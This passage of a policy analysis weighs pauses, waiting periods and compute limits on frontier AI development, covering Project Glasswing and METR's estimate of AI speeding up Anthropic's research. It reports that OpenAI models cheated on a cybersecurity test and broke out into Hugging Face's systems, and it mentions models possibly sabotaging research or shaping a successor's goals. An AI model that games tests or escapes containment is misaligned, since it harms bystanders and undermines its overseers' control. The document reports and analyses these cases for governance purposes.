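Whether a delay lasts also depends on where better algorithms come from. The research group MIT FutureTech found that most past gains in pre-training efficiency came from methods that work best in large runs. Researchers limited to small runs might overlook similar methods and would have less reason to look for them, so fewer unused improvements would pile up under a cap. But a method that seemed modest under the cap could turn out to be much better once developers could use it in a large run.

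OpenAI may recently have caught up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation for the sharp fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss that Cotra and Denain analyzed. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model known as Spud, which its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, the company then had unused research and chips, and trained a series of larger models over the next five or six months.

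gw does not claim to be certain but considers this the explanation that others must beat. If it is right, catching up explains at least part of the sevenfold acceleration. That does not make *m* equal to seven, because the baseline is the whole period from 2022 through 2025, which includes the stalled years, and nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have advanced without the problem. The standstill also affected only pre-training. OpenAI's products kept improving throughout, and their test scores did not jump as its loss did.

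### The AI Futures Project's model of a loss limit

When OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits on pre-training loss, Larsen and colleagues modeled how capability would develop under that and other restrictions. They treated a loss limit as a cap on general capability, and assumed that research on algorithms would continue. Capability stays flat under the cap while unused methods accumulate. If the standard is relaxed, or one company breaks it, capability can rise very quickly and may return close to the original trend.

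An actual limit on loss would create a somewhat smaller overhang, because post-training could continue to improve. The model also applies to the other proposals. If companies had to move chips away from research on improving AI, they could later move them back and cause a spike in progress. Dean and Larsen, who favor this approach, roughly estimate that limiting such research to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very fast progress once AI systems do the research) by a year.

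Someone can leak or steal unused algorithms while the restriction is still in force, a risk that unused chips do not carry. A rival outside the agreement could then apply the algorithms immediately, benefiting from research done by a company that honored the limit.

Larsen and colleagues still support the limit. They argue that an overhang makes a restriction harmful only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time does good. The table of gained and lost months shows this comparison. They add that developers might never use the overhang all at once, because the limit could last or governments could lift it slowly.

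### Whether a pause makes progress dangerously sudden

Critics of a pause worry most that AI progress will be too fast afterward. Suppose a company builds the first AI system that can replace its researchers. The more chips the company has, the more copies it can run. A reader of the AI Impacts essay estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. At that ratio, the company could run about 1,250 copies on the chips that trained the system. If its stock of chips had quadrupled during a pause, it could run about 5,000. Research could then speed up far more abruptly than if the same system had appeared earlier.

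*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* develops this objection. It treats money, hardware and software as separate overhangs and calculates the maximum speed of progress. If advanced AI is close, pausing work on more efficient software can raise that speed considerably, because developers would start with more hardware for their automated researchers. The model does not estimate total risk, and a fast transition in 2030 could still be safer than a slower one in 2027 if people had learned enough in between.

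Governments could prolong the delay by lifting the restriction gradually. If they limited capability growth to 1.25 times its old speed after the 12-month pause, developers would not return to the original trend until month 60. A capability level originally due in month 12 would arrive in the 22nd month. People would still have 12 extra months with the old models, but only about two and a half fewer with the newer ones.

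AI Impacts therefore advises anyone designing a ceiling on training to plan how it will end, perhaps by raising it in steps or replacing it with safety audits. Carlsmith also thinks it misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He would have developers meet a safety standard before each new stage, and decisions would take into account how quickly unapproved projects are catching up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) likewise regards it as a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume in a worse position. He sees more promise in pacing, which lets governments speed up or slow down development depending on how well institutions are coping.

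It is hard to guarantee that a delay will end gradually. AI Impacts notes that a law can expire, a court can strike it down, or a government alarmed by a rival's progress can repeal it. Such a repeal is especially likely when the overhang is large, because a government that fears losing a race will want its companies to use everything they have.

Another reply is to limit research on algorithms as well, as Larsen and colleagues would prefer. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds moderate evidence that such limits will be ineffective if compute keeps growing, since many existing methods improve with scale. A related problem in the backfire model is that chips continue to accumulate while software stands still. Both problems shrink if the policy also slows the growth of the chip stock, so a limit on algorithm research makes more sense as part of a wider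 restriction than on its own.

### When time is most valuable

Everything in the table depends on how useful a month with one generation of models is compared with a month with the next. Amodei thinks the difference is enormous. He compares studying the risks of 2023's models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, and says current models offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong. On this view, a pause in 2023 would have added months of little value and might have left less time with today's models. A year or two gained now could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

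AI Impacts agrees that time is more useful late in AI development, when researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. Governments may also be more ready to act by then.

Supporters of an earlier pause wanted time to develop safety protocols and rules, which do not require advanced models. If engineers had started work on secure meters for AI chips in 2023, they would be three years closer to finishing. But they could have done that work without a pause, so the argument for that pause depends on whether it would have made governments and companies take the work more seriously.

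Carlsmith mentions another reason to pause early. As AI spreads the ability to make biological weapons, waiting may become more dangerous. A pause that begins after this happens leaves people exposed to the new danger for as long as the pause lasts, so starting earlier is safer.

Waiting for the most valuable moment also assumes that people will recognize it. Until recently, the most bullish forecaster behind the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave even odds that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all concluded that this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A government that had used the earlier forecast to plan to act a year before the critical point might already be late.

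Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that developers are only a year or two from learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants to pause research on improving AI as soon as possible, which he thinks would also show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If China proved determined to race, he would want development to resume only as fast as needed to avoid losing to it.

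Amodei and Lifland agree that time is valuable now. They disagree about how much time safety research needs, and so about whether pacing within the United States could be enough. Neither has a reliable way to measure how quickly the risk falls. If Lifland is right, a year's delay is mainly useful for arranging a longer one, which is how Dean and Larsen propose to use theirs.

### How long a delay is worth its cost

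Delay has drawbacks even if nobody cheats and no overhang builds up, because people die each year of diseases that safe superintelligence might cure. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom found that a slowdown of a few years at most would generally serve them, even if the initial risk from superintelligence was very high, because the value of waiting depends on how fast that risk falls.

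Carlsmith notes that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%, or roughly 10% over a century. On these figures, even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both these deaths and that risk, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He would also give future generations more weight than Bostrom's analysis does.

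The calculation also gives a reason to end a pause. If safety research stalls, each further year adds the ordinary risks of waiting without reducing the risk from AI. Carlsmith therefore criticizes proposals to keep a restriction in place until someone can formally prove that AI is safe.

### Whether developers use the time for safety

The evidence on this is thin, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI tightened its security during its halt in September 2026, but the halt lasted only a week or so, which is enough time to repair known weaknesses but not to do much new research. Anthropic's delay lasted six weeks, and it moved 100 or more employees to safety work. If they stayed only for the delay, that would be about 12 person-years of work.

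Both examples measure effort, and neither shows how much safer the next models will be. Amodei will decide in January whether to extend Anthropic's delay, so for now the company judges its own progress. He has also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether the company follows its safety commitments and help assess its training methods and finished models. They could also see whether the employees who changed jobs are still doing safety work a few months later.

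Companies have strong reasons to use a delay to improve their training methods. Lorica reports that Anthropic itself has raised this risk. If gw's account is correct, OpenAI did this when its pre-training stalled. That stall was a technical failure and wasn't meant to benefit safety, so it is weak evidence of how a company would behave during a deliberate delay. It does suggest that a developer will work on better training methods by default if a restriction stops its largest runs but leaves its researchers, chips and commercial goals unchanged.

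## Harms that arise from release and use

The sixth premise of the argument for slowing training is that the harms that matter depend on new frontier models. Even a well-used delay helps only if this is true. It is true of some harms but not others, depending largely on the stage at which each harm starts.

### Where harms start

Loss of control can start before a model has customers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an attack on Hugging Face that happened during a cybersecurity test. According to Epoch AI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model were trying to cheat on the test, and combined at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems to break in. Anthropic's models also got into outside companies' systems during tests, though Anthropic says the models did not find or use any complex flaws.

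The Hugging Face attack required models that could find and combine several unknown flaws, so slower training would probably have delayed it. Slower training would not have fixed the weakness that let the models out of the test. Limits on testing and internal use address that danger more directly.

Outsiders can begin misusing a model once they have access to it. In the fall of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built complex software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Goemans and colleagues cite this as an example of how attackers can get more out of an existing model. A training pause that began that fall would have kept stronger models from the group, but the group would still have had the model it was already using.

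Biological misuse depends more on new models, because older ones gave novices less help. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner cites OpenAI's warning, published with its Deep Research agent, that tests suggested its models would soon be able to give novices real help in creating known biological threats. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can also intervene there. Slower training would delay models that can guide a novice through more of the work.

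Many everyday harms don't require a frontier model. From 2013, for example, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model that treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of possible fraud in claims for childcare benefits. A cap on large training runs would not have prevented this. Criminals can also commit fraud without a frontier model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes criminals who took over a bank customer's email account, made fake phone calls and tried to transfer $1.5 million. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, helped the bank stop them, so without that model the bank would have had one less defense.

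Job loss depends on how quickly employers adopt AI as well as on what it can do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note that US unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Companies need time to build products and reorganize work around new AI capabilities. Slower training would therefore do little to prevent job loss in the next year or two, though it could delay the automation of work that current models cannot do.

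Restricting the leading companies might reduce the concentration of power by letting smaller ones catch up, or increase it if the leaders help write the rules and use them to protect their position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals for pacing all benefit Anthropic. He doubts that evaluators working inside the company would stay independent, because if Anthropic's own employees earned five times as much, the evaluators would eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors work under similar conditions, but they have legal authority.

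| Harm | Where it starts | Example | Likely effect of slower training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Testing and internal use | OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face | Delays more capable systems; existing ones can still escape |
| Cyberattacks | After release | A state-sponsored group's use of Claude Code | Delays stronger attacks; leaves present ones untouched |
| Biological attacks | After release, then in a laboratory | OpenAI's warning about help for novices | Delays better guidance |
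| Fraud and discrimination | Everyday use | The attempted bank transfer; Dutch benefit checks | Mostly none |
| Job loss | Everyday use | Little sign in US employment figures so far | Little at first, perhaps a delay later |
| Concentrated power | Development and release | Anthropic's choice of who could use Mythos Preview | Uncertain |

Some harms arise only when many people or companies use similar systems. Goemans and colleagues give the example of AI agents in financial markets, where one agent's mistake could set off reactions by others. Testing a single model before release would not reveal this risk, and slowing development of the next model would not remove the agents already trading.

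### Critics who would govern use

Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote the 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots" on the dangers of large language models, replied to the 2023 pause letter three days after news of it. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they wrote that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems." They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They regarded the letter's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary and a distraction from these problems.

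They wanted companies to document their training data and model designs, disclose when media is synthetic, and answer for what their products produce. These rules also cover work done before the products are in everyday use. Companies collect data before training, and some of the workers the rules were meant to protect developed post-traumatic stress from filtering models' outputs. A pause would have left the existing products on sale and the companies that made them in charge.

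Gebru and colleagues' claim that the more dramatic dangers are hypothetical has been harder to defend since 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. But their point about responsibility still applies, because OpenAI chose how to run the test and how well to contain it.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species, and they expect it to change the economy slowly because organizations are slow to adopt new tools.

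They do not rely on this argument for misuse, because a criminal can use a new tool without waiting for an organization to adopt it. Instead, they consider whether attackers or defenders gain more. Programmers have for years had fuzzers, tools that feed software unusual inputs and expose flaws far faster than a person could. Anyone could download them, but defenders had better access to their own code and used fuzzers to make it safer. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's models planned and carried out a break-in at Hugging Face, which a fuzzer does not do.

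Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could give attackers the advantage for a time, as the first internet worms did. They mainly worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have weak defenses. They would rather fund testing and repairs for these targets than rely on restrictions on AI companies. Better defenses help protect a hospital whoever attacks it, whereas a restriction that depends on a single chokepoint fails if somebody finds a cheaper way to train.

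Kapoor and Narayanan also consider the political drawbacks of trying to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. To succeed for long, governments might have to license models, ban open weights and perhaps control where researchers travel. Such measures restrict people who have done nothing wrong, to prevent harms that may not happen. Kapoor and Narayanan call export controls on chips a modest intervention, but expect them to delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months.

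In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) add that some of the industry's fiercest critics share its chief executives' assumption that capabilities will decide what happens to society, so these critics try to slow capabilities. The three take rapid progress seriously but think institutions will determine much of its effect. They grant that slowing change can gain valuable time, and want far more of that time to go into resilience, which they call the most neglected defense. Few companies or officials can improve resilience by themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government has been poor at all three.

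Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, draws the sharpest line between use and development. In *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), he calls rules on AI in hiring, lending, medicine and policing feasible and notes that they are already taking effect. He thinks attempts to restrict the development of more capable models face three obstacles:

- Inspectors cannot verify compliance, because AI training has no equivalent of uranium and looks like other computing from outside.
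- Countries break agreements that cost them much. Many did so with climate targets, and limits on AI would cost them military strength as well as money.
- AI also improves medicine, farming and science, so doctors, farmers and many others would press governments to lift a restriction.

Koonin's first point is too strong for frontier models. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" to build a capable system. This may be true of adapting an open model, but a frontier training run takes a data center large enough for outsiders to notice. His third point counts more against a permanent ban than against a six-month delay. He would still have American developers keep records of tests and incidents for a government body that could require them to reduce risks.

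### What rules on use cannot reach

The usual reply to these critics is that nobody can police the use of a dangerous model once its weights are public. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues, for example, that outsiders can't detect someone using a local model to develop a weapon of mass destruction. A law against such use would still let prosecutors punish anyone they caught afterwards, but punishment would not undo the harm from a biological attack.

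Some rules on use are easier to enforce than others. An employer that screens job applicants with AI is a known organization, so regulators can demand its records or fine it, even if it runs an open model on its own computers. An anonymous criminal with a private copy of the model is much harder to reach.

Governments can watch the physical steps that such criminals take after using the model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, and Koonin wants more international agreements on narrow measures like this. He also warns that AI may weaken the checks by helping people design dangerous sequences that are not on any list. The checks would then need to improve as models do, and slower frontier development would give the people who run them more time to make those improvements.

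Rules on use also come too late for harms that occur before release. Hugging Face was a bystander to another company's test, and no rule about hiring or lending would have protected it. The case for restricting new models is therefore strongest when a harm requires new abilities and nobody can stop it at the point of use. Autonomous escape and biological attacks by novices fit this description much better than discrimination or ordinary fraud.

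### Adaptation buffers

Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that society can benefit from a delay even if a dangerous ability eventually spreads. She distinguishes policies aimed at the most capable models from those aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The most capable models take more and more resources to train, while a fixed ability gets cheaper over time, so a policy aimed at that ability has to keep up with its falling cost.

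Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with large enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She therefore thinks permanent restrictions on access would be intrusive and unlikely to work.

She would use the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer." The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when bad actors can get it. During this time, governments and companies can repair software, prepare for emergencies, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a related argument that adaptation should complement limits on what models can do.

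The buffer gets longer if better tests and forecasts give an earlier warning, or if the ability takes longer to become widely available. Slowing the leading developer helps only if it has one of these effects. Suppose experts foresee a hacking ability three months before the leader has it, and similar models become widely available six months after the leader has it. The table shows what happens if the leader's model arrives four months late.

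| | No slowdown | Only the leader slows | Leader and followers slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts foresee the ability | Month −3 | Month −3 | Month −3 |
| The leader has the model | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Similar models are widely available | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 10 |
| Total time to prepare | 9 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| Time in which defenders can use the leader's model | 6 months | 2 months | 6 months |

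If followers keep their pace, slowing the leader adds no time to prepare and takes away four months in which defenders could have used its model. If the followers slow down too, because they depend on the leader or because the rule covers them, everyone gains four months. Even then, the extra months come before the new model exists, so people must be willing to prepare for a danger they know only from a forecast.

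A developer can also finish its model on schedule and give access only to defenders. They then get the full six months with the model, as long as nobody steals it. Restricting access doesn't help prevent accidents inside the company, and outsiders must trust the company's choice of defenders.

Toner recognizes that fast progress could make any buffer too short, particularly if several new dangers arrive at once. She also limits the idea to misuse. People have long adapted to criminals having more powerful tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less hopeful that adaptation would protect them from a loss of control.

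Gebru and colleagues object to a society that adjusts to whatever a few powerful people decide to build. This fairness objection applies to any plan that relies on adaptation. With a buffer, others such as hospital technicians and volunteer programmers do much of the work, but the developer chooses when the buffer begins.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

Anthropic deliberately created a buffer on April 7, 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing. It gave organizations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of selling the model. Anthropic said this general-purpose model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security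 researchers*, Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to give the software industry time to prepare.

The buffer was short from the start. According to Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later and says that it can also carry out advanced cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI began a similar program for trusted partners on May 7. If Anthropic had trained Mythos a few months later, GPT-5.5 would presumably still have come out in April.

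Glasswing's partners found flaws quickly. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which it considered serious.

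Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By May 22, it had reported 1,596 flaws and the projects' maintainers had patched 97, according to the company's count quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical.

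Anthropic gave three reasons. Many reports were recent, and programmers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Some programmers had fixed flaws without announcing it. Programmers were also overloaded, and a few asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches strange and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of them. Anthropic has stronger evidence that Mythos is better at carrying out attacks, because the UK's AISI found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

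Nolan (2026) recalls in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic initially considered Mythos too dangerous to release. After a nine-week restricted period, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on June 9. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that certain questions about cybersecurity and biology go to the older Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. A version with fewer safeguards stayed restricted. Eighteen days before the release, Anthropic had written that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

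If the safeguards worked, the June launch did not end the buffer for hacking, because attackers could not simply buy Mythos's full abilities. The buffer would end when someone got around the safeguards or published an open model of similar ability, and open models were only about six months behind. The number of patches kept growing after June, but the number of reports grew much faster.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
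|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week and received about 150 new reports. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

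VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gives a lower count of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the figure of 629 also includes patches by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. The larger number better measures protection, since a patch works whether or not the maintainer replied.

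Many of the unpatched reports may not describe real dangers. Outside security firms had examined about 17% of the possible flaws (6,376) and judged 94% of those valid. But Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 reports without such a check. Of 34 published reports from its scanner about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the project decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity, and had yet to assess nine. Maintainers had to spend time on false reports as well as real ones.

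The public count also leaves out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, where the signs are better. Epoch AI found that 21 major software organizations disclosed about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490. Companies often disclose a flaw when they release the patch, so the increase probably reflects many repairs. The increase cannot all be credited to Glasswing, since Poleg notes that it was already under way in February, and more people were looking for flaws.

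VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding, and concludes that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could also mean that patches arrived in time, or that some attacks have gone undetected. Nobody knows how many serious attacks would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April.

A slowdown in training could have given defenders useful time too, because much of the work did not need Mythos. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product for businesses, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a model already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could work quickly because they were fixing their own code. For open-source software, time alone would have helped less. At 23 patches a week, another six weeks would have added about 140 patches, while thousands of reports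 were waiting. Anthropic accordingly promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to move its support from finding flaws toward fixing them and getting the repaired software to users.

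## Restricting other stages, or several at once

Besides restricting training, governments could limit how companies use AI in their own research, how they divide their computing power, which algorithms they study, which models they release, or how many copies they run. Some of these limits would cover activities that a training limit misses, but each also has gaps.

### AI's use in AI research

A company that finishes a stronger model can use it to help build the next one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). A limit on training runs does not prevent this, since researchers keep the models they already have. AI Futures Project suggests a more direct rule, which would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.

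Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much weaker version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and describes the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models.

The effect of each wait can be estimated roughly from Anthropic's capability index, on which the company's best score rose by about 3.3 points a month from June to November 2026. If that pace continued, researchers would have to work with models this far behind the newest one:

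| Waiting period | Proposed or adopted by | Gap on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, as an experiment | 1.5 points |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei, for a law | 6.5 to 10 points |
| 9 months | AI Futures Project | 30 points |

For comparison, GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart. A nine-month wait would take away a lot of help, while a 14-day wait would take away hardly any.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI needs six more generations to escape human control, six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. He acknowledges that this estimate is generous because it assumes all progress stops during each wait. In practice, researchers would carry on with the previous model. Amodei says the wait may grow, and that even a short one keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

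To enforce such a rule, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Anthropic's wait exempts safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Safety research is hard to separate from other AI research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

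Companies could get around a waiting period in other ways. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities," so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Anthropic's promise covers its own new models, so its researchers could still use a competitor's.

Besides slowing research, a long wait would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor's goals. Customers would probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it, the reverse of the present order, so the public would have more warning. The rule would have the most effect if self-improvement turned out to be fast, so people who doubt that it will be fast should expect the rule to impose little burden.

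### What METR found at Anthropic

How much a waiting period would slow a company depends on how much AI already contributes to its research. The best public evidence on this is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

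METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this result falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

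METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI now causes about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speedup. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

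Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic said it was plausible that the speedup had exceeded 2, though it thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

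The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

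A doubling of progress implies a much larger gain for individual researchers. Cotra notes that progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each normally contributes half and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

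Better methods require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments is unchanged, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten times, with wide uncertainty, because new ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, but their self-reports are weak evidence because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

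METR's figures also give a rough ceiling for what a limit on research use could achieve. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI supplies 40% of current progress. A complete ban on using AI in research would therefore cut the company's pace to 60% of today's. A nine-month rule would slow progress less, since older models are useful too.

### How companies divide their compute

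AI Futures Project proposes instead to regulate what companies do with their chips. Each frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Requiring 100% for customers would amount to a pause, and the group suggests this as a stopgap because it needs little preparation.

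This would be a large change for Anthropic, which used less than a third of its compute for customers in the first half of 2026.

Companies could try to turn their work for customers into research. For example, an outside firm might buy access to a model, generate training data with it and sell the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Companies could still stockpile training data before the rule took effect.

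The safety minimum depends on publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. If a company used the safety share to improve its models, it would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its competitors. But researchers may avoid testing their ideas on the company's best models if they must publish the code, which would make the safety work less useful. Any published advances in capability would also reach developers in other countries. The group would start the minimum at about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

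In the group's model, the full 70% and 25% minimums apply once AI fully automates software engineering. The group assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. In the model, most of the extra time from a fixed division of compute comes while AI is still relatively weak. The nine-month rule allows faster progress at first and slows it more when AI is more capable, which is when the group thinks extra time is most valuable.

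In Dean and Larsen's example, a company starts with 66% of its compute on capabilities, and the restriction cuts that to an effective 10%, which is 15% of the original amount. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, and the researchers get as much done as before, the company finds better methods at about 39% of its former rate, the square root of 15%. If most of the researchers are AI systems that run on the same restricted chips, it finds them at 15% of its former rate.

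Auditors would need the company's own records to check any of this. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic agreed to let METR examine how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, but dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. The voluntary arrangement failed to produce the figure this rule depends on.

The group would also have officials measure capabilities and adjust the minimums as they learned more. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

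### Limits on algorithm research

Some supporters of a slowdown, including Scher and colleagues, also want to restrict research on algorithms, so that better methods do not undermine limits on compute. The restriction would apply to work that needs no large training run, including work by universities and small companies.

But small improvements are very hard to police. Suppose a company publishes a way to clean training data and says it makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. Months later, outside researchers suspect that the method also improves reasoning. By the time officials have tested it, competitors have copied it, and no government wants a diplomatic dispute over a 12% gain in efficiency. Ten such gains compound to a threefold improvement, which is about a year's progress by the lower of Ho and colleagues' two estimates.

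A ban would also need wide agreement on what counts as dangerous research, and in the United States it might conflict with free-speech law, as controls on encryption code did. Governments could instead limit algorithm research by restricting the compute available for experiments, which would affect large experiments most. Many important methods show their value only at scale, so this might slow most of the important research.

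Another option is to make all AI research public, as countries do in *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement. A company that cannot keep a discovery to itself has less reason to pay for it, and outsiders can check what the company is working on. The group is less keen for the United States to do this alone, because China could use the results without sharing its own.

### Release and large-scale use

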